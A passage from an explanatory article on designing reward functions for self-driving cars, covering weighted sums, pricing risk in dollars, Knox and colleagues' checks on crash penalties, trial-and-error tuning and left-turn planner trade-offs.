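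It also matters where the square root is applied. If the planner takes the square root of progress at each step and then adds up the results, a car that covers a metre in ten steps of 10 centimetres scores 10 × √0.1 ≈ 3.2, while a car that covers it in one step scores 1. The square root was meant to permit a sensible compromise, but applied this way it would reward the car for moving slowly.

The two robotics papers instead combine the terms with a weighted maximum, which scores each option by its largest weighted shortfall. The option with the lowest score wins. With equal weights, forcing through and staying at the line each score 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and creeping scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so creeping wins. The method can reach every Pareto-optimal option. However, the score depends only on the worst term, so if two turns both do worst on margin and are equal on it, they score the same even if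 one is twice as jerky. A maximum over a whole drive also can't be split into the single-step rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning needs.

### The same metre beside a child

A different problem arises when the rate at which people trade one term for another changes with the situation. Suppose a car can leave one metre more room when passing something at the kerb, but doing so takes one second longer. Most people would choose the quicker way past a rubbish bin on an empty road, but nearly everyone would want the extra metre if they were passing a child.

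Let the reward give *a* points for each second saved and *b* points for each metre of room. Preferring the second on the empty road requires *a* > *b*, and preferring the metre beside the child requires *b* > *a*. No pair of numbers satisfies both, and taking square roots doesn't help, because both cases trade the same second against the same metre.

Fixed weights can work again if the features describe the context. The engineer could make room beside a child a separate term, with a weight of 5 per metre, and leave the weights at 1 for a second of travel time and 0.5 for a metre of room beside anything else. The planner would then take the quicker way past the bin and the wider way past the child. But other circumstances also matter, such as darkness, rain or a ball rolling into the road, and they can occur together. Five yes-or-no circumstances produce 32 combinations, each of which might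 need its own weight for a metre of room. Sharp boundaries also cause abrupt changes. If the child term applies only within 10 metres of a child, the weight on a metre of room increases tenfold when the car crosses that distance.

Engineers can also let the weights change during the drive. *Planning on the fast lane* (2020) proposes this because linear rewards set by experts do not generalise across many driving situations. In the earlier *Driving Style Encoder* (2019), a neural network chose new weights at every planning cycle, and the planner used their average over recent cycles so that the car's behaviour would not change abruptly. The researchers tested it on a prototype vehicle in sharp curves, at traffic lights and in ordinary lane following. They had switched off the prediction of other road users' intentions, so the trial did not cover situations like the child at the kerb.

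In the system by Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, which also responds to passengers' remarks, a language model receives a description of the scene and returns a whole number from 0 to 10 for each weight. Any two nonzero weights can therefore differ by at most a factor of ten. That range is probably wide enough to express differences in driving style, but whether it can express how much more important it is to avoid a child than a bin depends on how the system scales its terms.

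At any one moment these planners still minimise a weighted sum, but the hard judgement is now in designing the rule that sets the weights for each situation. If that rule is a neural network, it is much harder for an outsider to check than a printed list of weights.

### Absolute priorities and all-or-nothing success

Many people would say that no gain in progress can justify hitting someone. A weighted sum can't express this rule, because finite weights always set a rate at which progress can be traded for safety. Suppose a reward gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 1,000 for each metre of missing clearance. The planner will still give up half a millimetre of clearance to gain a metre of progress, because it loses 0.5 points and gains 1. A larger weight makes the acceptable shortfall smaller but never zero. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto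 Optimality* (2026) proves more generally that, where quantities vary continuously, no formula that combines the objectives into one number can reproduce a strict order of priority.

A loss of half a millimetre is negligible, so the theorem alone is a weak argument against large weights. Measurement error is a more practical concern. If the car's sensors misjudge a gap by 5 centimetres, the penalty in this example changes by 50 points, the value of 50 metres of progress. The planner may then brake or swerve in response to noise, while comfort and courtesy barely affect its behaviour.

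Strict priority also gives absurd results when it applies to a continuous quantity. If more clearance always outranked more progress, the car would never leave its parking space. People presumably have in mind a rule with a threshold, such as never passing within a metre of a pedestrian, that allows trade-offs once the car has met it. A rulebook, which ranks trajectories by rules in order of priority, can state such a rule without weights.

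Success can also be all-or-nothing. Knox and colleagues consider a score that counts a drive as successful only if the car reaches its destination without a collision. A weighted sum could use one feature that is 1 if the car arrives and another that is 1 if it avoids collisions, with each 0 otherwise. With a weight of 1 on each, a successful drive gets 2 points, but a car that hits a cyclist and then completes the trip gets 1, as does a car that never moves. Any positive weights give this partial credit, because each feature adds its points regardless of the other.

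Multiplying the features gives 1 for the perfect drive and 0 for everything else. Some benchmarks do this by multiplying the score by a pass-or-fail factor, called a gate. A weighted sum could also include the product as a third feature, so better features can fix the problem here too. But it isn't clear that anyone should want a pure all-or-nothing score, because it gives 0 to both the parked car and the car that hit the cyclist, and almost everyone would prefer the parked car.

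### Pricing every term in money

Knox and colleagues suggest avoiding weights by expressing every term in the same unit. The reward would be the expected change in net profit, in dollars, added up over everyone the drive affects. Outcomes without a market price would be valued at what people are willing to pay for them. Knox and colleagues knew of nobody who had trained a self-driving car this way, but they were surprised by how many of the prices already exist.

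The most important of these is the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, they would together pay $14.2 million and could expect one fewer death among them. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, with values up to 2025) gives $14.2 million as the current figure for the United States. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, so a reward in dollars would need regular updates.

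The department also puts a price on time. USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) works through a proposal to build a bridge or underpass at a railway crossing. Seven people died at the crossing in ten years, and trains delay 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each. The analysis uses the 2024 figure of $13.7 million for a life and $21.80 for an hour of one person's time. At those values, preventing the deaths is worth $9.59 million a year, and ending the delays is worth about $400,000 a year.

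Together the two prices give an exchange rate between time and risk. A one-in-a-million risk of death is equivalent to $13.70, or about 38 minutes of one person's time. For the car waiting to turn left, 20 seconds of its passenger's time is worth 12 cents, so forcing its way through would be worthwhile only if it added less than a 1-in-113-million chance of killing someone. If three other people were waiting behind, the time saved would be worth 48 cents and the limit would be about 1 in 28 million. Including the cost of injuries and damage would make both limits stricter.

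These prices make a bad exchange rate easy to spot. The 2018 reward by Isele and colleagues equates a collision with 200 seconds of waiting. At $21.80 an hour, that puts the price of a collision at $1.21, which is obviously too low.

Pricing risk in money also works for the child at the kerb. The extra metre is worth more beside a child than beside a bin because the child might run into the road, so the metre removes more risk. The price of risk can stay the same in both places. Instead of deciding what a metre is worth in each situation, the designer has to estimate how much risk it removes, and crash data can help with that. But the estimate has to be extremely precise. The decision to make a single turn would often depend on whether its risk is 1 in 100 million or 1 in 10 million, and no planner can currently tell the two apart.

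The prices themselves are open to dispute. In the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024), the US Consumer Product Safety Commission noted that willingness to pay depends on income and wealth. A reward that valued each person's safety by their willingness to pay would protect rich pedestrians more than poor ones. USDOT avoids this by publishing one figure for everybody, a moral decision that does not follow from the studies of willingness to pay.

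Children are particularly difficult to value because most of the underlying studies compare wages in safer and riskier jobs, and children have no wages. The commission's 2024 guidance provided for valuing people under 18 at twice the adult figure in some of its calculations. The commission withdrew the guidance in a notice in the Federal Register (2026), partly because the evidence came from a handful of surveys and partly because the value of a life would have halved on a person's eighteenth birthday. Many people would want a car to take more care near a child than the higher risk requires, but there is no agreed monetary value for that extra care.

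Even the value of a second varies with context. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, notes in a comparison of official values that federal guidance doubles the value of time spent waiting for public transport. If the same doubling applied to waiting at a junction, a one-in-a-million risk of death would be worth 19 minutes instead of 38.

A more basic objection is that the studies usually measure what adults would pay to reduce their own risk of death, whereas a self-driving car would use the figure to decide how much risk to impose on a pedestrian so that its passenger arrives sooner. Adding up dollars across people treats the two cases alike, but many people think they differ. Governments make comparable trade-offs when they set speed limits or fund crossings, but they do so in public and answer to voters.

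Some terms, such as the fear of a passenger whose car brakes late, have no accepted price. USDOT asks grant applicants to describe benefits they cannot put into dollars, and a reviewer can take those into account, but a planner would leave them out. Pricing in money is therefore much more convincing for time, injury, damage and fuel than for courtesy and fear.

### How much small changes in the weights matter

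The difficulty of choosing weights would matter less if slightly different weights produced nearly the same driving. Two recent studies appear to disagree about whether they do.

In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) simulated a car behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road with a 30 km/h limit, no oncoming traffic and a double line that forbids overtaking. They based the scene on a real case in which a Tesla running Full Self-Driving software stayed behind a cyclist. The simulated car could overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or keep following. The weights applied to the interests of a policymaker who wants the car to stay in its lane, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants room and does not want a car close behind for long.

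With equal weights, the overtake with the small gap scored highest and following scored lowest. As the researchers varied the weights, the winner changed abruptly. The large gap won when the cyclist had more weight, and following won when the policymaker did. The left turn in the example above changes just as abruptly. The car stays at the line at w = 0.49 and forces its way through at w = 0.51, because no weights select the compromise in between. The medium gap has no area of its own in the published map of winners, apart from possible ties. It may have been a similarly unreachable compromise, or another option may have been at least as good for all three people.

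The formulas for the three interests also affected the result. A car one metre over the double line still scores 0.82 out of 1 for legality at that moment, though some police officers would call any crossing a violation. The longer the car follows the cyclist, the lower the scores of both the driver and the cyclist, so following is penalised twice. Suryana and colleagues add a factor that lowers the total when the weights are unequal, but it is the same for all four options, so it cannot change which one wins unless it is zero, which makes them all tie. They tested a single scene and did not consult any real policymakers, drivers or cyclists.

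By contrast, changing the weights of the planner in *Driving is a Game* hardly affected its benchmark score. This planner combines forecasts of other drivers with a model of how they would react to the car, and the order in which it updated its expectations of each vehicle mattered far more than the weights did. Removing the progress term entirely lowered the benchmark score more than removing any other term tested. Removing the collision terms did more harm on a set of difficult lane changes than on the benchmark.

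The two results are compatible, because the studies varied different things over different ranges. Suryana and colleagues tried every division of weight among three people with conflicting interests. *Driving is a Game* tested only ratios judged reasonable and never gave comfort more weight than progress. Its planner also chose from candidates that already followed the lane, the direction of traffic and the speed limit, so even poor weights could not lead to certain kinds of bad driving.

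The two studies also measured different outcomes. The overtaking study recorded which option won, and the planner study recorded an average score over many scenes. An average can stay level while individual choices change, either because few scenes are close calls or because both choices score similarly on the benchmark. Hu and colleagues recorded choices for their own planner. They multiplied six of its weights, one at a time, by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. Halving the most sensitive weight changed the selected plan in 31% of planning steps, and halving the next most sensitive changed it in 21%. For the other four, the selection stayed the same more than 90% of the time.

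Some of those changes were probably too small for a passenger to notice, and others may have determined whether the car waited or went. None of the three studies asked people to compare the drives before and after the weights changed. The steady benchmark results are good evidence that moderate weight changes will not ruin an already sensible planner, but weak evidence that the weights match what people want.

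## Testing a reward on paper before training

An engineer can find some of a reward's worst faults without training a car by describing a few drives, calculating the return of each and checking whether people would rank them in the same order. Knox and colleagues turned this idea into eight checks and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They examined 10 of the 19 closely and wrote to the researchers for details missing from the publications.

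| Check | What to do | Result in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reward shaping | Look for terms that reward a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 clearly had them |
| 2. Preference order | Compare the returns of two drives that everyone would rank the same way | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Implied crash risk | Find the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score equally | None of 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
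| 4. Loopholes | Take a bad habit of the trained car, remove it on paper and see whether the return falls | No disastrous ones |
| 5. Missing outcomes | List what people care about and look for each item in the formula | All 10 lacked at least one |
| 6. Double counting | Look for two terms that measure the same outcome | No count given |
| 7. Trial and error | Ask how the designers arrived at the reward | All 8 teams that answered had used it |
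| 8. Incomplete description | Look for the full formula, the length of a time step, the discounting and the events that end a run | 9 of 10 left something out |

A reward that fails any of checks 1 to 5 is faulty. Knox and colleagues treat failing any of the other three as a warning to look more closely.

### Hints about how to drive

Reward shaping adds rewards for behaviour that the designer expects to lead to a good drive, so the learner gets feedback long before the car arrives. In the surveyed publications, designers rewarded cars for overtaking or for keeping their distance from other vehicles, and penalised them for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes or turning the steering wheel. Knox and colleagues found 13 clear cases of reward shaping and two debatable ones. One of the debatable cases rewarded keeping to the right-hand lane, which is a legal duty in some US states and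 only a habit in others.

Such hints are usually right, but exceptions are easy to think of. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Rewards for outcomes can conflict too. A fuel penalty discourages hard acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a crash. Knox and colleagues argue that this is less of a problem because, with the right weights, the crash term would easily outweigh the fuel term, and any trade the planner made between them would raise the total that people care about. By contrast, a planner that gains lane-centring points at the expense of other things may lower that total. The argument depends on having the right weights, which are hard to find.

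Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives a simple example of a harmful hint. A program moves around a grid and should reach a goal square quickly. If it earns 1 point for every move towards the goal and nothing for other moves, it can collect more points by stepping away and back forever than by arriving. If it instead loses 1 point for every move until it arrives, its return is minus the time taken, so the fastest route has the highest return.

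Some methods of shaping leave the best policy unchanged. The best known, from a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, assigns every situation a value called a potential and rewards only changes in it. Suppose an ordinary shaping term subtracts 0.1 points per metre from the lane centre every tenth of a second. A car that moves over by a metre for three seconds to pass a cyclist loses 30 × 0.1 = 3 points. With a potential of −3 points per metre from the centre, the car loses 3 points as it moves out and regains them as it moves back. The learner still gets immediate feedback, but the shaping adds nothing to the total for the drive, so it cannot make squeezing past the cyclist look better than moving over. Knox warns that designers often overlook the assumptions behind this guarantee. One is that the learner stores a separate value for every situation, and driving has far too many situations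 for that.

Of the 10 publications that Knox and colleagues examined closely, eight used shaping. None of the eight separated the hints from the reward for outcomes or discussed whether the hints were safe, and only two acknowledged the shaping. One of those two, a 2018 racing-game study by Jaritz and colleagues, reported that its cars did not take the best line through bends, partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

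Only three of the eight papers reported the return their trained cars achieved. The others used different measures, such as how often the car crashed. Without the return, it is hard to tell whether a car crashed because it had learned badly or because crashing earned more reward.

### A crash halfway or a parked car

To check the preference order, Knox and colleagues compared two cases. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. They assumed that anyone affected would prefer the parked car, and then calculated the undiscounted return of both cases under each reward. They could do this for only nine of the ten rewards they had examined closely, because the tenth came from a task in which collisions seemed to be impossible.

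The table below gives the results for five of the nine rewards. Dosovitskiy and colleagues published theirs in 2017 together with CARLA, a driving simulator that many later studies use. The reward by Isele and colleagues is for crossing an intersection, and the one by Chen and colleagues is for driving at close to 5 m/s on every road.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful trip |
|---|---|---|---|
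| Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Liang and colleagues, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Isele and colleagues, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Cai and colleagues, 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

(Knox and colleagues print −515.71 for the crash under the reward by Cai and colleagues, but that is a slip. Their own formula gives about −2,342, and their later results agree with it.)

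The first three rewards in the table score the crash far higher than staying parked, as do four others in the survey. Under the reward by Chen and colleagues, for example, the car covers half of a 125-metre route at 5 m/s, earning 5 points for each of 125 steps, or 625 in total. It loses 12.5 points for the time taken, 1 for leaving its lane and 10 for the collision. The collision penalty would have to exceed 661.5 points for the crash to score lower than staying parked.

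The exact returns depend on assumptions about route length and speed, but most of these gaps are too large for those assumptions to matter. Knox and colleagues report that the reward by Dosovitskiy and colleagues gives 1 point for a metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for total damage to the car, so no plausible route length would reverse that ranking.

### How much crash risk a reward accepts

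A reward can rank a crash, a parked car and a successful trip correctly and still favour reckless driving. In Knox's example, success scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that succeeds on nine trips in ten and crashes on the other has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. That is higher than the 0 for staying parked, although hardly anyone would get into a car that crashes on one trip in ten.

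To measure this fault, Knox and colleagues look for the point at which driving and staying parked score equally. If p is the probability that a trip succeeds, that point satisfies

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

Knox and colleagues call this value of p the reward's indifference point. It corresponds to a crash risk of 1 − p, and at any lower risk, driving scores higher than staying parked. Dividing p by 1 − p gives the number of successful trips for each crash. Since the crashing trip itself covers half the route,

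kilometres per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre on a 10 km trip and subtracts c points for a crash. A successful trip scores 10, a crash halfway scores 5 − c, and a parked car scores 0. If c is 3, the crashing trip scores 2, so driving scores higher than parking even when a crash is certain. If c is 100, the crashing trip scores −95, and driving has the same expected score as parking when the probability of success, p, is 95/105, or about 0.905. That is 9.5 successful trips per crash, or one crash every 100 km, including the 5 km driven before the crash.

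In general, the number of successful trips per crash is (c − 5)/10, so the distance per crash is

((c − 5)/10 + 0.5) × 10 = c kilometres

This holds for any c above 5. At 5 or below, the crash scores at least as well as the parked car. Each kilometre earns 1 point and each crash subtracts c points, so a car that crashes once every c kilometres scores zero.

| Crash penalty | Return of the crashing trip | Crash rate at which driving breaks even |
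|---|---|---|
| 3 | +2 | None: a certain crash beats staying parked |
| 100 | −95 | One per 100 km |
| 10,000 | −9,995 | One per 10,000 km |
| 1,000,000 | −999,995 | One per million km |

A designer who wants no more than one crash per million kilometres therefore needs a penalty of a million points. Few people would guess this from the formula, because a penalty of 100 points looks severe next to a reward of 1 point per kilometre.

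A penalty for standing still lowers the standard further. Suppose the parked car loses 20 points because it never arrives, and the crash penalty is still 100. Then p = 75/105, or 2.5 successful trips per crash, and driving scores the same as staying parked at one crash every 30 km instead of every 100.

Both of the surveyed rewards that score the crash below the parked car contain such a penalty. For the reward by Isele and colleagues, p is about 0.835, or five successful crossings for each crash. If a crossing is about 20 metres long, that is one crash every 110 metres. These figures assume that the car may wait for 20 seconds. Isele and colleagues used a 60-second limit at intersections with a blocked view. With that limit, the parked car scores −3 instead of −1, and driving breaks even at one crash every 47 metres.

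The reward by Cai and colleagues is the strictest of the nine. It subtracts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points for a collision at v metres per second. The cars drive at walking pace among pedestrians, which limits this penalty, and the maps are only 40 metres across. A car that fails to arrive loses 120 points. As a result, driving with one crash every 1.02 km scores the same as not driving.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers travel between crashes reported to the police. For a rough lower limit on that distance, they took the crash rate of 16- and 17-year-olds, who can legally drive, and multiplied it by 37 to represent drunk driving. They calculate that a car could crash 2,000 times as often as this drunk teenager and still be acceptable under even the strictest reward, which implies that the teenager crashes about once every 2,000 km.

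The comparison is loose. Police reports leave out many minor bumps, which the rewards count as collisions, and a crowded square is harder to cross than an average kilometre of American road. One of the nine rewards was for the racing game, and Knox and colleagues say it shouldn't be held to real-world standards. But these differences seem unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

### When a large penalty keeps the car parked

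The main objection to these two checks is that a large crash penalty can stop a car from learning to drive. A car that has just started training in a simulator may crash every 2 km. If it earns 1 point per kilometre and loses a million per crash, it loses about 500,000 points per kilometre on average. Staying parked is the best choice at that skill level, but a car that stays parked never improves. On this view, a low penalty is a sensible way to let the car practise and isn't meant to define acceptable risk.

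Knox and colleagues offer two replies. The designer can start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, so that driving earns a positive total reward from the beginning, or start with a small crash penalty and raise it as the car improves. In the example above, the total reward for driving is positive whenever the car covers more than c kilometres per crash. The penalty could therefore be 1 while the car crashes every 2 km, and rise to 1,000 once it manages 2,000 km per crash. It would end at the value that reflects the risk people accept, and only the reward with that final penalty would define good driving.

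They also point out that a fixed low penalty does not work well even as a training aid. As the car gets better, crashes become rare and the penalty affects the car's learning less and less, so someone eventually has to raise it anyway.

These replies seem right in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not test them and leave that to future work. Testing would probably be difficult when the acceptable crash rate is very low, because a car that crashes once in a million kilometres gives the learner almost no crashes to learn from, however large the penalty.

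The training software can also shrink a large penalty through clipping, which Knox mentions. Clipping limits every reward to a fixed range before the algorithm uses it. If the range is −1 to 1, a penalty of a million for a collision becomes −1, while a reward of 1 for arriving stays the same. A reward that passes every check on paper would then train the car as if one arrival made up for one crash.

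### Loopholes and missing details

Knox and colleagues found no disastrous loopholes in the publications they surveyed, such as driving in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. They suspect that the designers noticed the obvious loopholes and adjusted the reward, which would leave the subtle ones in place. Modern training can still uncover loopholes that nobody foresaw. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found no general method for validating driving rewards other than checking for loopholes, which they consider impractical to do by hand because nobody can list everything a car might learn to do. They suggest using software that automatically searches for dangerous traffic situations. The comparison with a parked car can be done by hand, because it takes only three returns and some arithmetic.

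The check for missing outcomes is more subjective, because there is no complete list of what matters in driving. All 10 rewards omitted at least one outcome on Knox and colleagues' own list, though most included progress, time and collisions.

The check for an incomplete description matters because the missing details change what the car learns. One of them is the discount factor, the number between 0 and 1 by which an algorithm multiplies a reward for each step until it arrives. Knox calculates that, with steps of a tenth of a second and a factor of 0.99, a reward loses 90% of its value after 23 seconds and 99% after 46 seconds. A collision penalty of 1,000 points 46 seconds ahead therefore counts as 10. With a factor of 0.9, which Liang and colleagues used, the 99% loss takes 4.4 seconds. A reader who knows the reward but not the discount factor can't tell whether it gives the car any incentive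 to avoid a crash half a minute away.

### Tuning by trial and error

All eight teams told Knox and colleagues that they tuned their rewards by trial and error, which may be one reason the crash penalties are so low. A designer who sees that a car won't move will lower the penalty, and nothing in the process prompts anyone to raise it again.

Knox and colleagues object to changing a reward to suit one learner, because the reward should define the task and changing the task makes comparisons with other learners unfair. They accept adjustments to hints that the designer keeps separate from the true reward, and changes to the reward itself when the designer learns something new about what people want by watching the car.

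Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested how much harm it does to design rewards by trial and error. They first surveyed 24 experienced reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error for their most recent reward. Their experiments used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. A simulated creature has 200 steps to move, eat and drink. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. Its true score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. A reward for this task is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

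Booth and colleagues trained creatures with 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by the true scores the creatures earned. They then changed either the discount factor or the learning speed and ranked the rewards again. The agreement between rankings was only 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

Switching algorithms had a similar effect. Across 107 rewards written by people, agreement between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one of these rewards, the creature stayed fed for an average of 46 of 200 steps under one algorithm and almost none under another.

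The problem may be slightly smaller than the low agreement suggests, because rankings also change when many rewards perform about equally well. But when Booth and colleagues repeated some of the most extreme cases, up to 1,000 times each, the differences remained.

They also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. On average, each person tried about four rewards. Of the 22 people for whom the comparison made sense, 15 discarded a reward that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, because the final reward suited the designer's own set-up rather than the task in general. A difference of four steps in 200 was enough to count as better, so some of these cases were mild, but others were severe. One person discarded a reward that kept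 the creature fed for 28 steps on average and chose one that kept it fed for 0.2.

Sixteen of the 30 people also made a more basic error. Their final reward did not describe the task correctly, so even a perfect learner would have behaved wrongly in at least one arrangement of the grid. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and gave it 1 point, with 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. Under this reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, because this earns 0.3 at every step, while walking to the food risks becoming thirsty on the way.

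The participant had ranked the four conditions by how good they seemed, without considering how the points would add up. 83% of the experts reasoned this way at some point, and only 30% mentioned accumulation. The driving reward with a crash penalty of 3 contains the same mistake. It correctly scores a crash as much worse than a kilometre of good driving, but the trip that ends in a crash still gets the higher total.

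The experiments used one toy task with a known true score, and driving has no agreed score of that kind. The closest parallel in driving comes from Jaeger and colleagues, who compared an older reward with many terms to a simpler one of their own. With small training batches, the average driving score was 34 with the older reward and 21 with the simpler one, so a team that tuned its reward using small batches would have chosen the older one. Larger batches raised the score with the simpler reward to 38 but ruined the results with the older one.

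### Whether practice has improved

Reviews since the survey show little change in how designers build rewards. In the 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues, 13 publications simply added their terms together and nine used hand-tuned weights, though some of the publications reviewed also appear in the earlier survey. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, examined about 100 papers that use CARLA. They list rewards that come too rarely to learn from among the field's persistent problems, which helps explain why shaping remains attractive.

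The reward in *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), for example, penalises distance from the lane centre, pointing in the wrong direction and departing from a fixed speed. Reaching the goal adds 200 points, a collision subtracts 500, and each unit of progress adds 50. If the unit is a metre, which would fit the reward's limit of half a unit per step, 10 metres of progress offset a collision.

The simpler reward by Jaeger and colleagues improves on shaping. The car earns points for the percentage of the route it completes, up to 100, and infractions such as speeding reduce the points it earns at that moment. A collision ends the run and subtracts 1 point. The reward doesn't include hints from a hand-written planner about where the car should be or which way it should point, and nothing scores higher than completing the route without an infraction.

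But this reward fails the comparison with a parked car, because a crash halfway along the route scores 50 − 1 = 49 and a parked car scores 0. On a 2 km route, the penalty would have to be 100,000 to match even the drunk teenager's rate of one crash per 2,000 km. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small on purpose, so that the car would not lose reward when it started to drive early in training. Knox and colleagues tried to answer this objection to large penalties.

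The low penalty also affects cars that do drive. Suppose one policy always completes 94% of the route and never crashes, while a second completes the whole route on nine trips in ten and crashes halfway through the other. The first policy scores 94 and the second averages 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 49 = 94.9, so the policy that crashes on one trip in ten gets the higher score.

The most practical advance is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which turns the check on preference order into a number. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced it to compare a person's preferences with those a reward implies. If there are no ties, it equals the number of pairs on which the two agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. Agreement on 12 of 15 pairs gives (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. The coefficient also works for preferences between gambles over outcomes,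 so it can cover crash risk.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether this coefficient helps designers. They asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft landing on a pad. All 11 could see the returns of 15 pairs of landings and which landing in each pair an expert preferred. Six also saw the coefficient, which was updated each time they changed the weights.

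Software trained on the rewards of those six landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. Both groups were very small and results varied widely within each, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The work was also still laborious, as people changed the weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

Muslimani and colleagues report that most practitioners still rely on trial and error, and *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, which Knox co-wrote in 2026, describes it as common even among experts. A high coefficient is also only as informative as the pairs used to compute it. The reward with a crash penalty of 3 would get a perfect 1 if every pair compared a completed 10 km trip with one that ends in a crash, because the completed trip always scores higher. The fault appears only when the comparisons also include a parked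 car.

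## Why a car pushes into an intersection, and what a courtesy term changes

The comparison with a parked car covers a whole trip, but a planner makes the same kind of trade within seconds. Take the car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. Suppose its reward subtracts 0.1 points for each second of waiting and 100 points for a crash, and the next comfortable gap is 8 seconds away. Waiting for that gap costs 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 points. Turning now costs 100 points multiplied by the probability of a crash, so the planner turns now whenever

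100 × crash risk < 0.8

With these illustrative numbers, the car goes whenever it estimates the risk of a crash at less than 0.8%, or one crash in 125 turns. Converted to dollars at the US Department of Transportation's value of time, the penalty for a crash is about $6.

Heavier traffic also raises the limit. If the next gap is 30 seconds away, waiting loses 3 points, so the planner will turn now at a risk of up to 3%. These figures assume that the later turn carries no risk. If it carries a risk of 0.5%, a wait that loses 0.8 points for delay loses 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 points in total, and the limit for turning now is 1.3%.

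The planner has only estimates of the risk, and it makes a new one many times while it waits. Suppose the true risk of turning is 5%, but one estimate in twenty comes out below 0.8%, which is low enough for the car to start moving. Over eight independent estimates, the chance of at least one that low is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Successive estimates in a real car resemble each other, so the chance would be smaller, but the car would still be most likely to go when it underestimates the danger.

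### A plan that ends in the middle of the junction

A planner looks ahead only for a limited time, called its planning horizon. Suppose a queue blocks the road the car is turning into, and the reward also gives 0.05 points per metre of progress. Within three seconds the car can advance 10 metres into the junction and earn 0.5 points. It will then stand across the oncoming lane until the queue moves, with a 1% risk of being hit, which subtracts 1 point.

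If the horizon is three seconds, the plan ends before the car has stood in the intersection for long. Entering scores 0.5 points more than staying at the line, so the car enters. If the horizon is eight seconds, the plan includes the danger of standing there, and entering scores 0.5 points less. The penalty for waiting makes no difference, because the car cannot leave until the queue moves. The 10 metres are no real gain either, since a car that stayed at the line would cover them later.

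*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) uses a five-second planning horizon so that from the start the plan can reach the far side of the intersection. Other research planners use much shorter horizons, and forecasts of other drivers get worse with every second a horizon is extended. A simpler remedy is to penalize any plan that ends with the car standing in the intersection.

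### Halfway across

Now suppose the exit is clear and the car has begun its turn, but an oncoming car is faster than forecast. Completing the turn carries a 3% risk of a crash. Stopping carries a 4% risk, because the car already blocks part of the lane, and adds another 8 seconds of waiting.

| Position of the car | Score for waiting or stopping | Score for going | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
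| At the line | −0.8 | −3 | Wait |
| Half across | −4 − 0.8 = −4.8 | −3 | Go |

Halfway across the intersection, the planner accepts a 3% risk that it would have rejected at the line, and most people would probably want it to. The mistake came earlier, when the car entered. Entering commits the car to crossing, but a planner that makes a new decision every tenth of a second may not account for that. It can edge forward a metre at a time, incurring little penalty for each metre because the car could still stop, until stopping has become more dangerous than continuing.

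A planner could allow for this at the line. If entering has a 10% chance of leading to the situation in the table's second row, it lowers the expected reward by an extra 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 points. That leaves only 0.5 of the 0.8 points to cover all the other risks of the turn, so the planner would have to find a safer gap.

Other weights lead to the opposite fault. With a crash penalty of a million points, the limit falls from 0.8% to less than one in a million. If imperfect sensors and forecasts keep the risk estimate from ever falling below 1 in 10,000, the expected penalty for turning is always at least 100 points. A planner with a five-second horizon would lose only 0.5 points by waiting until the end of its plan, so it waits. Five seconds later it faces the same choice, because the plan to wait never includes the turn that the car must make eventually. A planner that looked far enough ahead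 would find that every later turn carries the same penalty and that waiting only loses more points, so it would either go or take another route.

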